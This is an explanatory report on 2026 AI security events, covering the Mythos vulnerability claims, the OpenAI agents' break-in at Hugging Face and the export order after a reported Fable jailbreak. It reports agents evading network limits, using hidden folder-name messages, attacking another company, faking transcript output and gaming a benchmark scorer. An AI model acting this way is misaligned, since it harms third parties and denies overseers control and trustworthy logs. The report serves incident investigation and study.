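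Anthropic reported on 22 May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Outsiders can't check most of that total, since companies rarely publish such flaws before repairing them. The company also reported that a separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects had found 23,019 possible flaws. By then reviewers, mostly outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

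The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* mixed up the two counts. It reported 10,000 flaws across 1,000 open-source projects, with only 97 patched. The dashboard text copied by Openwall (2026) shows that the 97 came from the open-source scan, so that figure doesn't measure how many flaws the partners repaired.

In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compared the scan's totals with Anthropic's public ledger of findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 26,153 findings, of which only about 10% had reached maintainers. The ledger listed 202 findings as fixed, or 0.8% of the total, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers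 51.3%.

The 0.8% fairly reflects how little had changed in the software, but it is a poor measure of how many findings were real, because nobody had yet checked most of the 26,153 and maintainers can't repair flaws they haven't heard about. Maintainers had fixed about 9% of the findings Anthropic had sent them, excluding withdrawn and duplicate entries. Garrity also doubted the company's claim that over 90% of checked findings were real, partly because it had withdrawn or merged more ledger entries than maintainers had fixed. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry can count as withdrawn merely because someone edited its details. A better reason for caution, according to the same page, is that "true positives" include flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

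By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 629 (about 12%). Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had examined. These totals cover all Claude models, so they can't show how much Mythos Preview contributed.

### Which claims held up

The evidence since April supports some of Anthropic's original claims and narrows others. Several remain unresolved.

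| Claim in April | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Far better than earlier models at writing exploits | AISI's simulations, ExploitBench, ExploitGym | Supported |
| Finds real flaws that experts had missed for years | The FreeBSD flaw, Mozilla's repairs | Supported |
| Thousands of high- or critical-severity flaws | Outside reviews and maintainers' ratings | Narrowed: thousands of real flaws, many less severe |
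| Working Firefox exploits in 181 attempts | Anthropic's repeat test without two bugs | Narrowed: mostly two bugs, no sandbox |
| A leap in finding flaws | Small models, curl, partners' results | Unresolved |
| Exploits for every major operating system and browser | Published cases for some of them | Unresolved |
| People without security training can get working exploits | Anthropic's account of its own staff | Unresolved |
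| Surpasses all but the most skilled humans | Praise from experts, no controlled contest | Unresolved |

The claim of "thousands" of severe flaws is the hardest to classify. If the findings still unreviewed in May were like the reviewed ones, the open-source scan alone had found nearly 3,900 severe flaws, and the partners' total would add far more. But the 89% agreement on severity in April's small sample now looks too favourable. Maintainers know their software well, though they may also prefer a lower severity rating because it gives them more time to make repairs.

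The unresolved claims need different evidence. Someone would have to give Mythos and an older model the same software and budget to settle whether Mythos was a leap in finding flaws. Claims about closed-source systems are harder to check because Anthropic's dashboard covers only open-source software. Evidence on amateurs would have to come from people outside an AI company who have no experts nearby.

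Anthropic also warned that attackers might benefit before defenders did. Open Source Security's *VulnCheck State of Exploitation* (2026), a podcast with Garrity, reported in August that the number of recorded flaws had risen sharply but the number exploited by attackers had not grown year over year. This is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because the data covered January to June and the public had no Mythos-class model until 9 June.

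### When developers claim that a model is safe

In April, Anthropic claimed that a model was dangerous. A few good demonstrations can support a claim like that. Claims that a model is safe often rest on the model failing tests of dangerous capabilities, which is weaker evidence.

A critic argued in 2025 that AI developers' evaluation reports mostly did not support the companies' safety claims. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results but seldom explained why those results meant that a model was safe, or what results would have led them to conclude otherwise. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Its o3 model had matched or beaten human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI did not explain how it could tell that o3 was not yet capable of giving such help. Google DeepMind reported Gemini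 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. For one set of hacking simulations, Anthropic wrote only that Claude Opus 4 had "achieved generally higher performance" than an earlier model.

The critic's main point is hard to dispute, since a reader can't check a conclusion without knowing how the company reached it. This doesn't mean the models were unsafe. The companies may have had good reasons that they did not publish, and publishing some details of biological tests could help people who want to cause harm. The critic also accepted that some of the unexplained decisions might be justified.

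Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview was clearly better on hacking. It described the Firefox test in enough detail for outsiders to see its limits, and included the version without the two bugs, which gave critics their best figure. It no longer treated one public benchmark as informative, because the model solved every task on it. It also said that outside testers had used simulations without active defences, that the model had found no new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox, and that more computing time would probably improve its results. One company's report on one model can't show that the whole industry has improved, and these results mostly supported a claim of danger.

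Anthropic's claims about safety were harder to match with tests. It called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin, meaning that the model did what its developers intended more reliably than earlier ones. But the company had seen a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, mostly of earlier versions. In one, a tester told a model to escape a sandbox. It did, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky those versions were when it first let staff use them. Its automated tests had not closely imitated long sessions on networked computers, where such incidents happened. The company has since added tests, but a good score on them is still better evidence about short simulated tasks than about a model working for hours with little supervision.

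## Establishing what happened in a reported AI incident

Investigators can't rerun an incident the way testers can rerun a hacking test when somebody doubts the score. If an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) does something outside its task, investigators have to work from the traces it left.

The developer's logs record the agent's commands and often the reasoning it wrote before each one, but the developer decides who sees them. The victim's records show what reached its systems, though usually not who sent it or why. Combining the two in one timeline can expose mistakes in either. An outside investigator who can read the raw logs may also find things that neither company noticed or wanted to publish. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 produced all these kinds of evidence, and the public account changed as each appeared.

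### How two companies found the same attacker

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had got into part of its production systems and taken some internal data and credentials. It had a log of more than 17,000 events and had reported the attack to the police, but it did not know whose model was responsible. It suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but both guesses were wrong.

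According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alarm went off inside OpenAI's research network. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to the attack, and had also found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's first contact to 16 July but otherwise describes the same sequence.

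This match is better evidence than either company's announcement. The companies kept their records separately, and neither had a reason to make them match until 20 July. Two unrelated attackers would be unlikely to share both a storage account and an OpenAI server, even if they had found the same leaked password.

The match also counts against the suspicion that OpenAI invented the incident for publicity. Companies can gain from advertising danger, and OpenAI's announcement was partly promotional. It described "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for its restricted-access programme. Hugging Face had something to promote too. It used an open-weight model to analyse the attack, after commercial models refused because their safeguards misclassified the investigators as hackers, and it advised others to keep an open-weight model ready. But The Record's *OpenAI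 models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that Hugging Face had disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI claimed responsibility. Hugging Face also reported the attack to the police, so a hoax would have required it to make a false report.

### The accounts published in July

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 software flaws, without the filters that normally block hacking. The models had a connection for installing software packages but were not supposed to have general internet access. They found a previously unknown flaw in the program that supplied the packages, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to obtain "test solutions". Axios (2026) reported this under the headline *OpenAI says Hugging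 Face breach caused by one of its models*, although OpenAI had said two were involved.

Hugging Face then published a longer timeline. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces its summary, which reports about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the attackers reached was five datasets that seemed related to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, and concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the answers.

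The two companies' agreement about the motive is weaker evidence than their matching records, because Hugging Face marked its view as an inference and OpenAI had contributed to the timeline. Hugging Face could see what the attacker did on its servers, and it had recovered some logs from an outside machine that the attacker used as a base. These sources gave it little reason to suspect hundreds of cooperating agents, and its summary refers throughout to "the agent".

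Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI promised a technical report, but its president, Greg Brockman, would not answer journalists' questions while the company was still investigating.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let three investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days at its offices over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, reports what they learned from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another.

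OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Some had impossible tasks, because nobody could exploit the assigned flaw in the way the task required. On 8 July one of these agents discovered that it could leave messages for others in the names of folders on a shared server. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The unreleased model powered about 95% of them.

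The figure of 700 agents comes from an AI classifier that counted any activity clearly intended to help the attack, including searching the internet for leaked Hugging Face passwords. It may therefore include agents that took part only briefly.

The investigators also corrected the account of the agents' motive. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to submit a "flag", a secret string meant to prove it broke into the target. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But some had read the paper introducing the benchmark, and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the assigned flaw. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and many hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face.

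An AI model tagged the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
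| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or transcripts were for about 30. OpenAI's first account was therefore incomplete, but not false. The investigators did not have time to check the tags in detail, so the ranking of motives is more reliable than the exact numbers.

OpenAI had not switched on the check that the agents were trying to get around, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags on the first day and received full marks. A good score on the benchmark would therefore not have shown that they could exploit the flaws.

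### What the agents did and why

It is easier to establish what the agents did than why they did it. Two companies' records show that the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The evidence for their motives is mostly the reasoning they wrote as they worked, which might omit or misdescribe what influenced them. OpenAI tries not to train models on this reasoning, so training gives them less incentive to make it look good.

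Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another judged the activity malicious and refused to join. A third proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. Such objections rarely changed what the agents did. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents tried to.

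Explaining an incident can also mean explaining why training produced a model that behaves this way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) offers two explanations. During a training run that contributed to the unreleased model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and training sometimes rewarded it. OpenAI also taught its models to work in teams, and believes this teamwork carried over to agents it meant to keep apart. Both explanations are plausible, but METR and Redwood agreed not to investigate the training, so the support for them comes from OpenAI's own account.

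### How complete the evidence was

On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six, then estimated from a larger sample that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

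OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set. The investigators repeated the check with 100 messages and traced all but one to an agent in the new set or to a script that such an agent had probably written. With one miss in 100, the true share of untraceable messages could be as high as nearly 5%, at the 95% confidence level. The check covered only the main message board, but agents had also communicated elsewhere.

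The fuller set changed the findings. On the third visit, the investigators discovered that agents had learned to fake the output of commands in their own transcripts to try to deceive the scorer. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such fakes. All the ones they found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that printed "SPOOFTEST" instead of "REAL". But the investigators could not rule out better forgeries, because those would be hard to spot. Anyone who relies on an agent's logs for an incident report therefore has to establish whether the agent could alter them. The victim's separate records are a partial safeguard.

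The investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days because many ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not clearly identify this as deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

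The investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential information from their report. It allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They wrote that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions. They stood by their conclusions and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important except where they noted it. The findings on the agents' behaviour are well supported, but judging whether OpenAI had been careless requires other evidence.

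### The warnings before July

OpenAI provided some of that evidence itself. In its first announcement, it had called the test environment "highly isolated". The technical report describes agents leaving notes for one another on the package server from 12 May, and reaching the internet through it by 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity around that time. On 27 June, after a security alarm, staff found agents using the server as a message board during an ExploitGym test and decided not to stop the test. On 4 July the agents overloaded the server and it went down. OpenAI repaired it, fixed the flaw it knew about, and resumed testing on 7 July.

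These admissions are more credible than the claim of isolation because they make OpenAI look worse. They also qualify OpenAI's statement that its own security team discovered the activity. The alarm of 19 July concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own network, and that attack had not contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had already shut the agents out. OpenAI conceded that earlier signals could have triggered a sooner response. But no outsider has published a check of whether the list of warnings is complete, and METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess the safeguards.

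After the August reports, Breached.company (2026), a small security site, corrected its early story of a single agent acting over a single weekend. It then counted "four independent accounts", from OpenAI, Hugging Face, the METR and Redwood team, and JFrog, which makes the package server. That count is too high, because the METR and Redwood team read OpenAI's logs and took technical details of the attack from OpenAI and Hugging Face, and OpenAI used the team's work in its own report. There are two largely separate sets of records for the break-in itself.

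### What "escaped" and "rogue" leave out

Fortune (2026) called the events a "rogue AI incident" in August, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warned that developers can no longer guarantee that agents won't "swarm and escape".

The published accounts describe agents that got around the limits on their network access and ran commands on other people's machines. This is serious, but it is different from a model copying itself onto a computer beyond its developer's control, which the word "escaped" might suggest. If a model had copied itself in this way, switching off OpenAI's servers would not have stopped it.

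Both words also leave out what people did. OpenAI gave the agents hacking tasks, removed the filters and let them share a server. It ran some of them for days on tasks that may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach rejects "rogue" and distinguishes between what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed.

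OpenAI's mistakes don't fully explain the agents' behaviour. Each agent had instructions to use one particular flaw, and many continued after writing that the attack was out of scope. "Rogue" is a fair description of that, but it is misleading if it suggests hostility to people. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators found only rare and weak attempts to hide anything from humans.

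Axios also reported that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This forecast may be right, but the METR and Redwood report is evidence about only one set of agents in one badly contained test.

### Incidents with less evidence

Other organisations have disclosed smaller incidents. Anthropic has reported agents that left their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens of incidents at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 out-of-bounds actions by agents in its own hacking tests.

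These numbers are hard to compare because they count different things. Hugging Face counted every recovered command, METR counted agents, and the 19 actions could have come from one agent or from 19. Calculating a rate would also require the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. An organisation that reports many incidents may have badly behaved models, or it may look harder for incidents. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

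Incidents are harder to check when the victims are anonymous, as in an earlier case. In November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. It estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. Anthropic later corrected one claim about speed, from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

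Security researchers complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses and file hashes, that other organisations can look for on their own systems. Anthropic said in the report that it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some outsiders presumably had more information. It also said the hackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, which would leave few distinctive files to list. But internet addresses would still have helped, and the public had no victim's account to compare with Anthropic's.

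Even a full list of indicators would not have shown how much of the work AI did, because that evidence is in Anthropic's logs of the hackers' conversations with Claude. The answer also depends on what counts as work. If a campaign involved 5,000 commands and five human decisions, people took about 0.1% of the actions but may have chosen every target. According to the report, Claude also exaggerated its findings and claimed to have credentials that did not work. These failures make the automation less impressive, though disclosing them makes the report more believable.

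### How officials used the reports

The espionage report reached Washington before outsiders could check it. Senator Chris Murphy called for AI regulation to become a national priority immediately. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being played by people who wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta released such models, and LeCun offered no evidence that the campaign had not happened. Murphy's call for urgency also went further than the report justified, since most of the attempted break-ins had failed.

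After the Hugging Face incident, Schneier asked why the authorities were not prosecuting OpenAI under US anti-hacking law. He compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of control and led to its author's conviction. He also suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. A prosecution would have difficulty showing intent. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had none, and the intentions the agents wrote down are not those of OpenAI's staff.

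California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. That claim depends less on the number of agents or their interest in the scorer than on what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June. According to OpenAI's own report, staff had seen agents use the message board and reach the internet before the attack, which helps the state's case. OpenAI can answer that the people who led the response in July did not understand what this meant, and that the attack used previously unknown flaws. The lawsuit only makes allegations, but it could force OpenAI to produce internal records that METR and Redwood never asked for.

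The same month, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The Hugging Face evidence supports the first warning, at least for agents in a poorly isolated test. It has little bearing on the second, because the agents spent days attacking another company to get around a check that did not exist, rather than improving themselves.

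## Whether claims about Mythos caused the June 2026 export order

On 12 June 2026, the day after Warner spoke in the Senate, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The company had no effective way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials published no evidence for the order, and when Warner's sentence went viral about a week later, it seemed to explain the decision. Tom's Hardware wrote that the quotation "now appears to supply the missing context". According to the headline on Chomsky's article, the government limited access "after Mythos 5 penetrates NSA systems".

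### Four conditions for influence

To show that a claim influenced a decision, one has to show four things:

1. **Timing:** the claim came before the decision.
2. **Knowledge:** the people who decided knew about it.
3. **Reliance:** it was one of the reasons they acted on.
4. **Difference:** they would have decided otherwise without it.

Dates can usually show whether a claim came before a decision, but that proves little, because many things happen before any decision. Showing that decision-makers knew of the claim and relied on it takes records or testimony from people who were present. It is hardest to show that the claim changed the decision, since nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

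How much a claim contributed to a decision is also a matter of degree. Suppose a ministry bans a fictional model, Heron 2, a day after ministers hear a tester's report that its safeguards failed and a senator's speech about its hacking skills. In 100 such weeks, they would impose the ban 90 times. Without the report they would impose it 5 times, and without the speech 88 times. If neither claim ever makes a ban less likely, 85 of the 90 bans (94%) depended on the report and only 2 (2%) on the speech. The speech made almost no difference, even if the ministers quoted it.

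A claim can also influence a decision and still fail the difference condition. If the ministers relied on two warnings, and each would have been enough to bring about the ban, the ban would still have come without one of them. It then helps to ask a narrower question, such as whether the ban would have come that week or covered those models without that warning.

Officials sometimes cite a claim to defend a decision they had already made for other reasons. Such a claim may be true, and even a good reason for the decision, without having caused it. A stated reason is more likely to be the real one if officials gave it before they acted, if it fits what they ordered, and if they lifted the order once the problem was fixed.

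### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

Most accounts of the order begin with Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers tested Fable 5 after the model's release on 9 June and found what they described as a jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the matter on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

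In Politico's account, Amazon's warning was less accidental. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person who said Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback.

At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whether they had tested Fable themselves or had only heard about Amazon's result, in which case they and Amazon would count as one source. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported that Amazon and five other companies "found a workaround", but Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

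On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met to discuss the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then had three calls with officials and argued that the bypass was specific and less dangerous than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. Bessent and Cairncross disagreed. A White House official told Politico that they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof".

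Officials and Anthropic disagree about much of what happened that afternoon. Officials said Anthropic had told them that Amodei was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false". David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything.

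The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a message every minute, and Fable stopped responding at 9:59 p.m. The 90-minute deadline came from the earlier call, but The Decoder attributed it to the letter, which would have made Anthropic three hours late.

According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction. Amodei read the letter, realised that it effectively meant taking the models offline, and called Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal.

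### The reasons officials gave

The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on a copy of the letter. It did cite two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026): a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the use of the regulation odd, because the letter named no military-intelligence use and applied to foreigners from every country, including allies.

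If Lutnick's goal was to take the models offline, the legal grounds were at most part of his reason. Chomsky, citing unofficial sources, wrote that export controls were the fastest way to block the product.

Officials told reporters more. On the day of the order, one told Axios that the department had acted because another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos. The next day, according to Fortune (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak in Fable, and that the administration had reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused to act. On 14 June an official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls. Although the jailbreak was part of the explanation from the first day, the emphasis shifted to the company's behaviour, which officials could criticise without revealing technical details.

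According to anonymous sources cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), another reason for the order was the White House's suspicion that a China-linked group had got access to Mythos. The Washington Post then reported, in Herrera and Nolan's summary, that some weeks before the order the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off the firm in question when the government asked.

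The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* pointed out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. The Post's report made Amazon look less responsible for the shutdown, but Albergotti had reported the suspicion about China two days earlier in Semafor, which Bezos does not own.

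### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the evening of the order, said that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, previously known flaws, and said other public models could find them too. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a strong interest in making the problem sound small.

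Anthropic also seems to have become less certain which evidence it was answering. In the text that Willison copied that night, the company said it had reviewed "the report". The version on its website has "a report that we believe is the basis of the government's directive" instead. If officials also relied on other evidence, such as the NSA's own work on the finding, Anthropic's rebuttal would not cover it.

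Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents, because the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders normally want. She is an outside expert, so her opinion is better evidence than Anthropic's. However, she judged Amazon's report, not whatever the NSA had concluded from it.

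Talks on 15 June left the controls in place. Administration officials still believed that users could disable some of Fable's guardrails and reach Mythos's stronger hacking abilities, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

### The security specialists' letter

On 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, published an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the order. The letter called Mythos models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. SC Media reported that the group thought the jailbreak had helped only with legitimate security work. According to AP's story of 23 June, the letter called it dangerous to take away the best defensive tools "without a good reason" while America's adversaries were advancing. More than 100 people signed at first, and nearly 150 had signed by 16 June, according to Axios'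 *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They included Schneier, Moussouris and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the NSA; Fortune (2026) lists several others.

Many of the signatories used AI for security work, so they were well placed to compare the models but also had a reason to want them back. The 150 signatories did not all judge the jailbreak itself independently. Moussouris had read Amazon's report, but it isn't known how many others had, and those who had not must have relied on her, Anthropic or the press.

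The same opinion appears in a lawsuit that the legal technology company Legion LegalTech filed against the government on 23 June. The complaint cites an independent reviewer who found the order "way out of line", according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The wording matches what Moussouris told Axios. If she is the reviewer, her remark, the specialists' letter and the lawsuit partly rest on one person's reading of a document that Anthropic gave her.

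An official had already countered the claim that Mythos was nothing special, telling Axios that no other model surpassed "the bar that Mythos set". Test results support the official on writing exploits but are inconclusive on finding flaws, which is what Amazon's demonstration was about, according to Anthropic.

### Who lost access

Because Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, the order affected Americans as well as foreigners. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers working from Canada, lost access to Fable. It told the court that the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

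Shin (2026) reports in *US export controls on Mythos* that South Korean agencies and companies had only just joined Project Glasswing when the order came. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the government's willingness to remove the best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" from foreign use undermined its own programme to sell American AI abroad (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

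The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and British agencies had said in April that they had access to Mythos through the institute, according to Axios. Like everyone else, the institute presumably lost Fable 5 and any access it had to Mythos 5. It may have kept Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover. Losing the newer models would have made it harder for a friendly government to check either side's claims about the jailbreak.

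DiMolfetta reported that about a week after the order, some NSA analysts were told they would lose Mythos too, though the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. The official who spoke to The Economist's defence editor said the NSA's red teams had also lost the model, because they had received it through Project Glasswing.

### How the order ended

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Mayer Brown reports that it exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter exempted no one from the requirement for Fable 5.

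The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, that the two models no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him publicly citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", where "now" suggests that something had changed.

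Anthropic had to satisfy the government before it got this letter. A US official told Axios that Anthropic's engineers came to Washington to show that they had already solved the problem. CAISI (the Commerce Department's testing centre) and the NSA judged the changes inadequate, so Anthropic made more. Agency heads then approved the result one by one, and the models returned on 1 July. Two days later, it was still unclear when and how allied countries would get them.

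The extra fixes are evidence that the safeguards had a real weakness. But the account comes from an official on the side that ordered the shutdown, and the government has not published its test results. Many security experts also say every current model can be jailbroken, so a determined tester would probably have found something to fix in any model.

### The case for the order and the case against it

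The case for the order starts with Anthropic's own statements that it had kept Mythos off general sale because of its hacking ability, and that Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. The public's protection therefore depended on those safeguards. Within days of the launch, Amazon told the government that it had got past them. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the warning hurt the company, which makes the warning more credible. The NSA looked at the finding and, by the White House's account, agreed. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily before issuing the order. If they were right, every day of delay gave attackers more time with the model, whereas Anthropic could restore a service it had paused. Even Mayer Brown, which calls the order unprecedented, accepts that the risk from foreign military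 intelligence services "has a factual basis in public record".

Part of the case against the order is that officials published no evidence for it. The one outside expert known to have read Amazon's report thought it showed nothing alarming. Jassy had said that his concern extended to other companies' models, but the order applied only to Anthropic. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all new releases.

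The order also drew legal objections. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power. The R Street Institute argued that the Fable order imposed mandatory licensing, which Trump had ruled out ten days earlier in his executive order on voluntary testing. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the Fable order was on "very shaky legal ground". The department withdrew the controls a week after Legion LegalTech sued, which left little for a judge to strike down.

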